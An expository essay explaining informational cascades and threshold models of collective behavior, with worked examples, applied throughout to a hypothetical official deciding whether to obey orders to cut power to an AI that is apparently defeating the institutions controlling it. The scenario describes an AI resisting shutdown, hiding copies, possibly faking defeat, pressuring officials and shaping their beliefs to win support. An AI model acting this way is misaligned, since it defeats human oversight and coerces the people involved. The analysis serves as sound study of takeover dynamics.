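# Informational cascades and threshold models of collective behavior, and what each implies for human support of an AI that seems to be winning

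## Two reasons to follow a crowd

Informational cascades and threshold models are two explanations of why people often do what others have already done. According to the theory of informational cascades, which economists set out in the early 1990s, people copy others because others' choices are evidence about which choice is better. In threshold models, which date from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter in the 1970s, each person who takes part changes everyone else's incentives to take part. Researchers have used one or both to explain fads, bank runs, elections and revolutions. Both also bear on whether people would side with an AI system that appeared to be winning a struggle with human institutions for control, and whether they would stay on its side.

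Consider an official in such a struggle whose office can cut the power to data centers that run the AI. Her superiors have told her to cut it, but the AI has asked her to leave it on. So far the AI seems to be defeating the courts, agencies and companies responsible for controlling it, and over the past week she has watched several colleagues in similar posts do what it asks.

She can interpret her colleagues' siding with the AI in two ways. They may know something she doesn't. One of them may have learned that copies of the AI are already running where no government can reach them, and concluded that resistance is hopeless. Their conduct is then evidence about who will win. Or they may know no more than she does, but by switching sides they have changed the risks she faces. Last week she would have refused alongside a dozen other offices, but now she would be almost alone and exposed to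 whatever the AI does to those who obstruct it. Meanwhile, the ministry has fewer and fewer people left to discipline her if she disobeys it by cooperating with the AI.

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Network Effects*, a chapter of their textbook on networks, call the two reasons to follow a crowd informational effects and direct-benefit effects, and treat them as fundamentally different. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research on patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had turned them down. This is a nearly pure informational effect, since such a patient gains nothing from agreeing with strangers and the refusals matter only as evidence about the kidney. Easley and Kleinberg's example of the fax machine is an almost pure direct-benefit effect, because a buyer could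 know everything about the device and still find it worthless until other people owned one.

### The terms of the problem

In their basic form, both theories deal with a binary choice. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of deciding whether to join a riot. For the official, joining means helping the AI or publicly supporting it, and not joining means either actively resisting it or staying out of the matter. This is a simplification, since an AI might benefit almost as much from officials who merely stop resisting as from officials who help.

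She has two kinds of information. A private signal is imperfect evidence that only one person sees, such as a report from her own engineers that they have found and erased the AI's backup copies. Public information is evidence that everyone sees and knows the others see. *Cascading Behavior in Networks* (2010), another chapter by Easley and Kleinberg, gives an example of why it matters that people know what the others know. Four vice-presidents must each decide whether to confront an unpopular chief executive at a board meeting, and each will do it only if at least three of them do. Each knows how two of the others feel but not how the remaining one does. So each knows that three people are willing, which would be enough, but nobody acts because nobody can be sure that the others know it too. If three of them all know one another's views, and know that they do, those three go ahead. By the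 same logic, news of an AI's success may have a different effect if it reaches every official in a separate private message than if it appears on television.

Suppose she starts with no idea who will win, so her odds on the AI are 1 to 1. Suppose also that her signal, like each colleague's, is right two times in three, so a report favorable to the AI is twice as likely if the AI is going to win as if it is going to lose. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, she multiplies her odds by that ratio. One favorable report raises her odds to 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. An unfavorable report halves the odds, so one report of each kind leaves her where she began. When signals are equally strong, only the difference between the number of favorable and unfavorable ones affects the belief, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 review.

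Her colleagues' choices enter the same calculation. Suppose her own report is unfavorable, but two colleagues have joined, each deciding independently because of a favorable private report. Her odds are now 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 that the AI will win, so if she only wants to end up on the winning side, she should join despite her own report. If she then learns that the second colleague had no report and copied the first, one factor of 2 drops out and the odds are even again. Two people have still joined, but their choices reflect only one person's evidence. The theory of informational cascades is largely about how large this gap between headcount and evidence can become.

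This arithmetic assumes that the officials' choices reveal information about who will win but do not affect the outcome. In a real struggle they might well affect it, since every data center that keeps its power makes the AI harder to beat. That would be a payoff externality, which means that other people's choices change what one's own choice yields, apart from any information they reveal. One can test for this by imagining that the official already has all the information there is, so her colleagues' conduct can teach her nothing. If their conduct still changes what she stands to gain or lose by joining, because it leaves her more exposed or shifts the balance of forces, a payoff externality is present.

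When a person's payoff from acting depends on how many others act, she has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before she does. Granovetter places it at the point where her net benefits from acting begin to exceed her net costs. Easley and Kleinberg derive a threshold from a game in which people gain by matching their neighbors. We can apply this game to the official by assuming that she gains 3 for each colleague who cooperates with the AI when she does, 2 for each colleague who refuses when she does, and nothing for a colleague who chooses differently from her. Her threshold is then two fifths, because cooperating and refusing give her the same payoff when two fifths of her colleagues cooperate (3 × 2/5 = 2 × 3/5), and cooperating gives her more when a larger share do.

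An equilibrium is a level of participation at which nobody else wants to join or leave. If all the officials had these payoffs and could watch one another, there would be two stable equilibria, one where everybody refuses and one where everybody cooperates. The tipping point between them would be two fifths. Above that level, more officials would join until all were cooperating, and below it, officials would drop out until none were. Real groups contain people with very different thresholds. An enthusiast for the AI may cooperate even if nobody else does, and a stubborn judge may refuse however many others cooperate.

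*Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of the threshold literature, explains fairly clearly how the two families of models are related. The models that descend from Schelling and Granovetter assume that people wish to do as others do, so an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. The cascade papers of 1992 cover some of the same ground, but they derive the wish to follow from what people believe and how they reason. As a result, we can infer little about motives from thresholds alone. An official who holds out after one colleague joins but gives in after a second may be responding to evidence, as in the sum above, or to danger, and she looks the same from outside in either case.

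### What the older explanations left out

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) began *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* with what they called localized conformity. For example, teenagers take drugs at one school but refuse them at another, and young men in England and America volunteered eagerly for the First World War, whereas pacifist feeling prevailed before the Second. They found four explanations for such uniformity in earlier work.

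One explanation for conformity is that groups impose sanctions on people who deviate. Timur Kuran, one of the economists cited for this explanation, has also written on preference falsification, in which social or political pressure leads people to profess preferences they don't hold. An example is an official who praises the AI in meetings but privately hopes for its defeat. A second explanation is positive payoff externalities. The standard example is driving on the right, a convention that is self-enforcing once enough drivers follow it. Some theorists have proposed that people simply like to conform, which could lead a population to adopt something as arbitrary as bell-bottom jeans. The last explanation is communication, in which people who choose early tell later choosers what the alternatives are worth.

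Bikhchandani and his co-authors accepted that sanctions, payoff externalities and a taste for conformity could each lock a society into a bad choice. But they thought these could not easily produce a sudden change of course, because this kind of conformity becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. Communication does not explain why large numbers of people go wrong together, since people should converge on the right answer if talk is credible and costless. To show that mass behavior can change quickly, they pointed to unmarried couples living together, which was a scandal in the 1950s and hardly drew notice in the 1980s; to colleges where students demonstrated in the 1960s and kept quiet in the 1980s; and to the rejection of communism, which started in Poland and soon spread through Eastern Europe.

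Bikhchandani and colleagues overstated the gap somewhat. They concede in a footnote that in Kuran's 1989 model, small shifts can, under particular conditions, change behavior that sanctions hold in place. Granovetter, too, had stressed fourteen years earlier that a very small change in the distribution of preferences could change the outcome greatly. Bikhchandani and colleagues reply that in such models a small shock has a large effect only when people happen to be near the borderline between two alternatives, whereas an informational cascade tends to bring them there because it starts on so little evidence.

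The disagreement is partly about which event is meant. In the sense that matters for the durability of support, fragility is how small a shock can reverse a behavior that has already spread. Granovetter's remark mainly concerns how small a change can determine whether the behavior spreads at all. A movement could owe its existence to one person's mood and still be almost impossible to reverse a month later.

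Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) expected most applications to mix information with sanctions, externalities and a preference for conformity, as in their example of a bank run. A depositor who sees a line outside the bank may infer that the people in it have heard bad news about the bank's loans. She also knows that each withdrawal leaves less money for her, even if the bank was sound that morning. Both are reasons to join the line. The official's colleagues may have been in much the same position.

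### Several meanings of "cascade"

The word "cascade" makes the two explanations harder to keep apart, because different disciplines attach it to different things. Economists use it narrowly. An informational cascade is a run of decisions in which each person does best to follow the earlier choices whatever his or her own private information says. The 2021 review separates this from a herd, which is simply the fact that from some point on everyone behaves alike. A herd describes conduct, while a cascade is a claim about what people do with their evidence, so a unanimous crowd does not establish that a cascade has taken place. (The economist Abhijit Banerjee, who arrived at essentially the same concept independently in 1992, though with a different model, called it "herd behavior", which has not helped.)

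Network scientists often use "cascade" to mean any chain of adoption in which one person's or one component's change sets off the next. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) uses a threshold rule to produce what he calls global cascades, and he applies the term to cultural fads, collective action and failures that spread through infrastructure. Infrastructure failures are not informational cascades, because a power line has no private information to ignore. Easley and Kleinberg likewise describe a cascade of adoptions in a model where people adopt only for the direct benefits. Some texts mix the two senses. *A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021) starts from the 1992 theory but also calls the resharing of social media posts an information cascade, although people may reshare a post just because they like it.

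In political science, "cascade" can mean nearly the reverse of what it means in economics. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Susanne Lohmann interprets the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989–91 as a cascade because they publicly revealed hidden information about the East German regime. In the economists' model, actions stop revealing anything once the cascade has begun. Political writers also use the term more loosely. Fischer (2013), in *Cascades of Collective Action*, opens with a passage from Lohmann's later work in which it covers public dissent, civil disobedience, demonstrations and riots.

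The narrow economic sense of "informational cascade" is useful for the official's problem because it identifies a specific reason for following. We can use "threshold cascade" for cases where joining spreads because each new participant pushes others past their thresholds. Either kind of cascade could fill her building with people who have left the power on. She would need to know which mechanism brought them over and how little it would take to bring them back.

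## How informational cascades work

The 1992 model leaves out sanctions, payoff externalities and any preference for conformity, so people in it follow others only because others' choices are evidence. Everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows that everyone else does. The best argument for the theory is that even under these conditions, large numbers of people can make the same wrong choice when their combined evidence is more than enough to identify the right one.

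### The first three decisions

In the simplest version of the model, Bikhchandani and colleagues have people choose one at a time whether to adopt a behavior, in an order that they all know and cannot change. Adopting costs ½ and yields either 1 or 0, the same for everyone. The two yields are equally likely at the start. A person should therefore adopt if she thinks a yield of 1 is more likely than not. She has a private signal that is right with probability p, where p lies between ½ and 1. She can also see what everyone before her chose, but not their signals. If the evidence makes the two yields equally likely, she tosses a fair coin.

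The official who must decide whether to cut the power adopts by joining the AI, and we can suppose that joining benefits her only if the AI wins. If each signal has a probability of p = 0.75 of being right, a favorable signal multiplies the odds that the AI will win by 3, and an unfavorable one divides them by 3. Two colleagues choose before her.

The first colleague has only his own signal, so he joins if it favors the AI and refuses if it doesn't. Anyone who sees his choice can therefore work out his signal.

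Suppose he joins. The second colleague then starts from odds of 3 to 1. If her own signal is also favorable, the odds rise to 9 to 1 and she joins. If it is unfavorable, they fall to 1 to 1 and she tosses a coin. Her joining is therefore weaker evidence than his, because she may have had an unfavorable signal and joined on the coin toss. She joins with probability 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.875 if the AI is going to win, and 0.25 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.625 if it is going to lose. Seeing her join therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.875/0.625, or 1.4, whereas seeing him join multiplied them by 3.

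If both colleagues have joined, the official should put the odds that joining is right at 3 × 1.4, or 4.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 81%. If her engineers then send an unfavorable report, the odds are divided by 3 and fall to 1.4 to 1, or about 58%, so she still joins. She would also join after a favorable report. Her own information no longer affects what she does, so she is in an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes with nearly the same title as the 1992 paper, derives a general formula for her belief after two adoptions and one contrary signal, (p + 1)/3, which is more than one half for any signal that is better than a guess.

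If her colleagues had disagreed, they must have had opposite signals, which would have canceled out. She would have been in the first colleague's position, with only her own signal to guide her, and the next official would have been in the second colleague's. The lecture notes compare this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until one side leads by two. Once one side has that lead, a cascade begins in its favor.

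The fourth official knows that she would have joined whatever her engineers had reported, so he learns nothing from her decision. He faces the same odds of 4.2 to 1 and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. The thousandth person sees that 999 people have joined, but before she consults her own signal, she should still be 81% confident that they are right. If her signal is unfavorable, her confidence falls to 58%, as the third person's did.

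The 81% figure depends partly on the assumption that undecided people flip a coin. In a later version of their review of the field, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that undecided people follow their own signals. Two matching choices then reveal two matching signals, and the belief rises to 90%. It stops there too, because the third person still ignores her own signal and the fourth learns nothing from her choice.

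### How often the crowd is wrong

With the coin toss, the probability that people end up in the correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

The formula comes from comparing the probability that the first two people both choose correctly, p(1 + p)/2, with the probability that they both choose incorrectly, (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Pairs who disagree drop out because they leave the next person in the same position as the first. The formula also gives the probability a follower should assign to the crowd being right.

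| Accuracy of one signal (p) | Chance that the cascade is correct | Belief of a follower whose own signal disagrees | Chance of no cascade after ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% | 53% | 0.08% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 58% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 63% | 0.0006% |

When signals are right three times in four, nearly one crowd in five settles on the wrong choice. A person who used only her own signal would be right 75% of the time, so seeing other people's choices improves her chances by only six percentage points. When signals are right 60% of the time, the improvement is about three points. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate in their review that people who watch others' actions always gain less than half of what they could gain by sharing all their signals, and that they gain almost nothing when signals are poor.

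A cascade usually starts early, which can be shown by taking people in pairs. The first pair fails to start a cascade only if the two people receive different signals, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the second person's coin flip then goes against the first person's choice, which has probability ½. The probability of both is p(1 − p), or about 19% when p is 0.75. If the first pair splits, the next pair faces the same odds. The probability that no cascade has begun after an even number of people n is therefore [p(1 − p)]^(n/2), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Since p(1 − p) is never more than one quarter, this probability is below 0.1% after ten people, even if the signals are barely better than guesses. On average, fewer than three people decide before a cascade begins.

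The outcome of a cascade therefore depends heavily on the order in which the evidence turns up. Suppose four officials hold two favorable and two unfavorable signals. Everyone joins if the favorable signals come first and refuses if the unfavorable ones do, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

Until the point where a cascade would begin, people who could see one another's signals would make the same choices as people who see only actions. After that, a follower with an unfavorable report might still join, but later people would see her report, and enough reports like it would eventually reverse the crowd's choice. The pooled evidence quickly becomes reliable. With p = 0.75, the majority among just eleven signals is right about 97% of the time, while the thousandth person in a cascade can be only 81% sure. An official who wanted to help her colleagues would therefore do better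 to circulate her engineers' report than to let them see her decision.

Letting people talk may not stop them from converging on a bad choice, because it is a much weaker condition than letting them see all past signals. *Taking the Road Less Travelled* presents a model in which people can tell one another how past choices turned out and what private signals lay behind them, yet often still converge on poor decisions. This happens partly because people ignore how their conversations would benefit those who choose later.

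### How general the result is

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove a result, Proposition 1, that applies beyond the case of two possible truths and two possible signals. The value of adopting may take any finite number of levels, and signals any finite number of strengths. Given the true value, signals are independent and come from the same distribution for everyone. Every signal has some chance of occurring whatever the true value is, so no single signal reveals it. Under two further assumptions, the probability that a cascade eventually starts approaches one as the number of people grows.

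One assumption is that signals have a consistent meaning. As the true value of adopting rises, the higher of any two neighboring signals must become more likely relative to the lower one, or at least no less likely. A higher signal therefore never gives anyone reason to think less well of adopting. The other assumption is that no possible value of adopting exactly equals its cost, which rules out ties in the long run. Without it, even a person who had learned the true value might be indifferent, and her own signal could keep deciding her choice.

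The proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose that someone far down the line still uses her own signal, and that everyone before her did too. Each earlier decision then revealed some information, so by the law of large numbers she can infer the true value almost with certainty. Her own signal adds almost nothing, and because adopting is definitely either worth its cost or not, she will ignore it. A cascade must therefore have started by the time she chooses. This argument only sets an outer limit on when cascades begin. Most begin far earlier, on much weaker evidence, and many of those are wrong.

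People don't have to choose strictly one at a time for a cascade to form, as long as enough of them choose after seeing others choose. Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for real cases in which people act in sequence, weigh their own information against what they see, and rely more on what others do than on what they say. They also preferred cases without sanctions or payoff externalities that would enforce uniformity. In one of their examples, a paper is submitted to a third journal, and the referee has heard that two other journals rejected it. Another comes from the political scientist Larry Bartels's work on American presidential nominations, where voters in later states appear to reason that the people of New Hampshire probably aren't far wrong. The referee is a clearer example of a cascade, since voters may also simply like backing a winner.

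### Banerjee's restaurants and Welch's share offerings

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) illustrates the same problem with two neighboring restaurants. A hundred people start out thinking restaurant A is better, at odds of 51 to 49. Each also has a private signal, all equally good. Ninety-nine of the signals favor B, but the one person whose signal favors A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels hers, so the second person relies on the initial odds and also goes to A. She would have done that with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice, and all hundred end up at A.

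If the second person had always followed her own signal, the third would have known of one signal for each restaurant. The third person's own signal would then have led her to B, and everyone after her would have gone there too. Going to A is the second person's own best choice, but it hides her signal from the ninety-eight people after her, who needed it to choose B. Banerjee calls the harm this does to them a herd externality.

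Banerjee's formal model differs from the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and his co-authors in that people have a continuous range of options, only one of which pays anything. Each person receives a signal with probability α, and a signal points to the right option with probability β and otherwise to a random one. Two wrong signals would practically never coincide, so a person whose signal matches an earlier choice knows that it is right. Everyone else tends to fall in behind the first option that two people have chosen. As a result, there is a fixed chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people try:

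(1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)].

Suppose half the people have signals and half of those signals are right. If people choose in turn and see earlier choices, the chance that nobody picks the right option is one third. If they chose without seeing one another's choices, about a quarter of them would pick the right option, so in a large population at least one person almost certainly would.

Banerjee concludes from this that a society can gain by hiding information. If the first people to choose cannot see one another's choices, those who have a signal follow it, and everyone who chooses later can learn from all their choices. Rewards for originality, such as giving most of the credit to the first researcher to reach a result, also reduce herding. They don't eliminate it, because the evidence from a large enough crowd can outweigh the reward for being first.

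*Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades* (Welch, 1992) applies the idea to companies selling shares to the public for the first time. When an issuer approaches investors one after another, later investors see whether earlier ones bought, and they may soon do best to ignore their own information about the company. Offerings should therefore succeed or fail quickly. An issuer may set the price low enough to rule out failure, and its underwriter, the bank that sells the shares, may want to sell in separate markets so that investors communicate less. Welch's model thus includes someone who cares which cascade occurs and has some means of influencing it. In the models of Banerjee and of Bikhchandani and his co-authors, the first signals arrive by chance and nobody tries to manage them.

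### One better-informed person who moves first

So far everyone's signal has been equally accurate. Now suppose the first person's signal is right 76% of the time and everyone else's 75%. The second person can infer the first person's signal from his choice. Because it is slightly more accurate than hers, she follows it whatever her own signal is, and so does everyone after her. The crowd is then right 76% of the time, down from 81% when all the signals were equally accurate, so a small improvement in one person's information leaves almost everyone worse off.

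If the first person's signal were instead slightly less accurate than the others', the second person would trust her own. Both choices would then reveal information, and if the two people agreed, the third would be about 90% confident that they were right. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss better-informed people under the heading of fashion leaders. They conclude that anyone trying to bring about a social change should concentrate on persuading the earliest and best-informed person, provided that the others don't know how that person was persuaded.

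A public announcement made before anyone has chosen can also start a cascade. If it is slightly more accurate than a private signal, even the first person follows it, and no private signal ever influences a choice. Public information released after a cascade has begun is generally helpful and can break the cascade.

The best-informed person might not go first. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their review that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, as some United States Navy courts still do. This lets junior judges give their own opinions before they hear from anyone whose judgment might overrule them. Where people can choose when to act, the best-informed person tends to go first, because he has little to gain by waiting to see what others do. In a model by the economist Zhang that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, each person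 knows how good her own signal is but not how good the others' are. Everyone waits until the person with the best signal acts, and then all the others immediately copy him, so the whole group acts on one signal.

If the officials in charge of the power supply could each wait before deciding, they might go a week without anyone siding with the AI and then all side with it on the same day. That change might reflect only what one well-placed official believed.

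### Strong signals and finely graded choices

The main theoretical objections are to two of the model's simplifying assumptions, that no private signal is ever overwhelming and that people can only adopt or reject.

In 2000, the economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen distinguished between bounded and unbounded private signals. Bounded signals limit how confident a person can become from private evidence alone. Unbounded signals set no such limit, and although very strong ones may be rare, somebody will eventually get one. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, Smith and Sørensen showed that with two possible truths and two possible actions, people are sure to learn the truth eventually if and only if signals are unbounded.

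Unbounded signals prevent cascades because even the thousandth person might have evidence strong enough to make her defy the crowd. If she goes along with it, the others still learn a little, because they can infer that she had no such evidence. If she defies it, they can infer that her evidence was very strong. Someone will therefore overturn a wrong consensus, and eventually everyone will settle on the right choice.

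Among the officials, such a person might be an engineer who personally erased the AI's last surviving copy. But it is unclear whether anyone could have evidence that strong in a struggle with an AI, which might be able to fake a defeat as well as a victory. If every report could be a forgery, signals would be bounded and the crowd could remain wrong.

A limit cascade falls between these cases. When signals are bounded but vary continuously in strength, the crowd's belief may approach, but never reach, the level at which private signals stop mattering. Each person still has some chance of going against the crowd, but that chance falls so fast that from some point on nobody does. To an outsider this looks the same as a cascade, and the crowd may be just as wrong.

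In Ho Lee objected in the early 1990s that cascades depend on people having limited choices. Suppose an official could name any number from 0 to 1 instead of only joining or refusing. She loses the square of the distance between her number and the truth, which is 1 if the AI wins and 0 if it loses. Her best choice is her probability that the AI will win. Anyone who sees her number and knows what came before can work out her signal, so every signal becomes public and the crowd eventually learns the truth. Cascades arise when an action hides differences in belief. Joining does this when it looks the same whether an official is 58% or 93% sure.

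A few more options don't necessarily help. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with the same squared losses and signals that are right 70% of the time. With only 0 and 1 available, the first person follows her signal and has an expected loss of 0.3. If a middle option of ½ is added, choosing it guarantees her a loss of 0.25, whatever her signal. She therefore chooses it, everyone after her does the same, and nobody ever learns anything from anyone else's choice. An official's middle option might be to stall, for instance by asking for written confirmation of the order to cut the power. If all her colleagues stalled, she would learn nothing about what any of them knew.

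A continuous range of options does not always prevent wrong herds. Banerjee's model has one and still produces them, because a choice that narrowly misses the best option is rewarded no more than one that misses by a lot. A person therefore has no reason to shift her choice slightly toward her own signal, so her choice doesn't reveal it. Continuous options prevent wrong herds only if people gain from such small adjustments. That condition fits an investor deciding how much to buy better than an official deciding whether to switch off an AI, though the official could still cooperate more or less eagerly.

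### What remains of the theory

Bikhchandani and colleagues reviewed three decades of such variations in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024. The working version of their review treats the complete halt in learning as a surprising result of particular assumptions. The information externality is much more general: people choose what is best for themselves without considering what their choices will teach others. This makes learning slower than it could be even where cascades are impossible, and people still tend to end up behaving alike.

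When private signals are bounded in strength, a crowd's behavior can never reflect more evidence than about two signals of the maximum strength. Once the evidence from the crowd's behavior outweighs the strongest possible private signal, nobody acts on their own signal, so further choices add no evidence.

With unbounded signals, the crowd does learn, but it may take an extremely long time. If very strong signals are rare enough, the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite, even though wrong choices are certain to stop eventually. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that no data could distinguish strong but extremely rare signals from signals that never occur, so they regard either assumption as acceptable in applied work. They also cite an earlier survey by the economist Douglas Gale, who noted that very slow learning may look the same as no learning. Smith and Sørensen's result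 therefore matters less to an official who must decide this week than to a theorist studying where beliefs end up, since a wrong crowd might correct itself only after the struggle was over.

Some departures from perfect reasoning would help people who decide later. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe work by Antonio Bernardo and Welch in which a few overconfident people trust their own signals too much. They sometimes choose badly, but others can infer what they know from their choices. If the second colleague had been slightly overconfident, she would have followed her unfavorable signal instead of tossing a coin, and if the others had known this about her, the official would have had better evidence. Laboratory tests can measure how far real people depart from the model in this direction.

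## How threshold and tipping models work

In a threshold model, the official watches her colleagues even if she can learn nothing from them, because refusing alone is more dangerous than refusing as one of fifty. Schelling and Granovetter showed that when people's choices depend on one another in this way, a group's behavior can change completely even if its members' preferences and information hardly change. The group can also settle into behavior that few of its members like.

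### Schelling's neighborhoods

Schelling developed his models of tipping to explain racial segregation in American cities. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he imagines a neighborhood where everyone would like to live, as long as the other race doesn't outnumber their own by too much. Each person has a different limit and moves out when the ratio exceeds it.

His first example has 100 white people and 50 black people. The most tolerant white person would accept two black residents for every white one, the median would accept equal numbers, and the least tolerant would accept no black residents. Black people's limits vary in the same way. Twenty-five people of each race could live in the neighborhood without anyone wanting to leave. But more white people would then want to move in, since half of the 100 accept equal numbers. Their arrival pushes the ratio past the limit of the least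 tolerant black resident, who leaves. That pushes the ratio past the next person's limit, and so on until no black residents remain. No mixture lasts, though from other starting points the neighborhood may become all black instead.

Schelling then makes the two groups equal in size and more tolerant, so that the median person accepts two and a half members of the other race for each member of their own. A mixture of 80 white and 80 black residents is now stable, but so are an all-white and an all-black neighborhood. No black person wants to be the first to move into an all-white neighborhood, though many would stay if enough arrived together. Moving from one stable equilibrium to another often takes a large disturbance or concerted action.

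After working out the results, Schelling realized that people who like mixed neighborhoods but don't want to be a small minority in one could have the same limits. The analysis therefore doesn't require anyone to prefer segregation.

Schelling cites a study by A. J. Mayer of a neighborhood of about 700 houses, a few of which went to black buyers in 1955. The third sale convinced everyone that the neighborhood would become mixed. A year later black families had bought 40 houses, and two years after that they made up more than half the neighborhood. Three houses out of 700 can hardly have exceeded many people's limits. Schelling suggests that white residents may respond to the number of black neighbors they expect, in which case tipping begins at whatever number makes them believe it will happen. He adds that leaving early makes sense only if leaving late carries a penalty, such as a lower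 sale price. An official who expects the AI to treat latecomers worse than early supporters would likewise have a reason to support it before her colleagues do.

A neighborhood need not tip at the typical resident's limit. Even if most white Americans would tolerate 20% black neighbors, a common estimate at the time for some eastern cities, Schelling expected tipping at quite different percentages. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* uses census data from 1970 to 2000 and reports tipping-like behavior in white population flows in most cities, at minority shares of 5% to 20%. But Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, tested Schelling's model on census data from the same period and found that it largely failed, so even the model's best-known application is open to dispute.

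### Expected and actual participation

Schelling soon extended the idea to other choices between two options. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but went without one because the others did. The player also thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

A payoff externality does not always produce tipping. Schelling examines cases in which each person does better by making one choice whatever the others do, although everyone would gain if enough people made the opposite choice. Giving in to the AI might be such a choice. Each colleague who refused might make the official a little safer, but giving in might still be her safest option however many refused. Her colleagues' choices would then affect her welfare without changing her decision. Tipping can occur only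 if the number of colleagues who refuse affects which option is better for her.

In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, Schelling (1978) set out a general model of critical mass. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he suggested applications as different as applause, jaywalking, bank runs and political revolutions. His diagram plots the number of people who take part against the number everyone expects to take part.

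*Threshold Models* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, has an example with ten people, whom we can treat as ten officials deciding whether to join the AI. One has a threshold of two, meaning she will join if she expects at least two participants. Another needs three, two need four, three need five, one needs six and one needs eight. The last will never join. To find how many will join for a given expected number of participants, we count the officials whose thresholds are no higher than that number.

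| Expected to join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually join | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If everyone expects five to join, seven do. If they then expect seven, eight join, and then nine. If everyone expects three, only two join, then one, then none. The expectations that come true are zero, four and nine. Zero and nine are stable equilibria, because participation returns to them after a small disturbance. Four is the tipping point, because participation rises to nine if the officials expect one more than four to join and falls to zero if they expect one fewer. The ten officials' preferences don't change, so only their expectations determine whether nearly all of them join or none do.

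The curve on the diagram plots actual participation, on the vertical axis, against expected participation, on the horizontal axis. A 45-degree diagonal marks where the two are equal. *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, a set of lecture slides that covers Schelling's examples, traces the process by going up from the starting point to the curve, then across to the diagonal, and repeating. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, more people turn up than expected and participation grows. Where it lies below, participation shrinks. An equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, and is a tipping point if the curve crosses from below to above.

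As in Schelling's neighborhoods, the tipping point may be well below the typical threshold. In another example from the same lecture notes, thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 60% of a large population, so the average threshold is 35%, but the tipping point is 20%. If people expect 25% to take part, 30% do, then 40%, then 60%, and then everyone.

Herbert Simon had applied similar reasoning to elections in 1954. If some voters want to back the winner, publishing an election forecast can make it come true. Several different forecasts may each come true if published, and then a forecaster whom the public believes can choose the winner. The AI would have the same power over the ten officials if they believed what it told them about one another's intentions.

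Committed supporters can have a larger effect than expected ones. Suppose someone gets unconditional commitments from two of the officials who need five participants. The official who needs two then joins them, followed by the one who needs three, and the process continues until nine have joined. If the officials had only expected three participants, and nobody had committed, nobody would have joined in the end. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Social Reinforcement*, study the smallest group whose change of behavior is enough to tip everyone else. They show that when one equilibrium is better for everybody, such a group can move the others to it.

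Groups can also tip into equilibria that are bad for everybody. Schelling remarks that a hanged man's body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, but nobody would say the man is all right.

### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from Schelling's work on segregation and made the differences between people central to it. In a riot, the risk of arrest falls as more people take part. People differ in how much safety they need and in what they would gain by rioting, so their thresholds differ. Instigators have a threshold of zero and riot even if nobody else does. Granovetter assigns a threshold of 100% to people who would never join. Two people with the same threshold may have little else in common, since a timid radical and a reckless moderate might both join once 30% of the group has.

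To work out how a riot develops, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are x or less. If 60% have joined after two rounds, then in the third round the rioters will be everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The same is true of any round, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

The riot stops growing when r(t + 1) equals r(t), which means F(r) = r. On a graph, this is where the curve F meets the 45-degree line. A riot that starts from zero grows until it reaches the first point where the curve crosses the line from above, because nobody still standing by then has a threshold low enough to join.

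Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, these two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first.

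Granovetter says newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker. Yet 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both crowds, so we can't infer from a crowd's behavior what most of its members want. Even if all the officials in a ministry join the AI, most of them may have had strong reservations about it.

The even spacing of thresholds makes this crowd unusually sensitive to small changes, so Granovetter also tried a more natural distribution. He gave the 100 people normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25, treating any threshold below zero as zero. He then varied the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary. The number of rioters gradually increases to about six as the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100 just past that point. By the same equation, about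 four people riot when the standard deviation is 12, and practically everyone does when it is 12.5.

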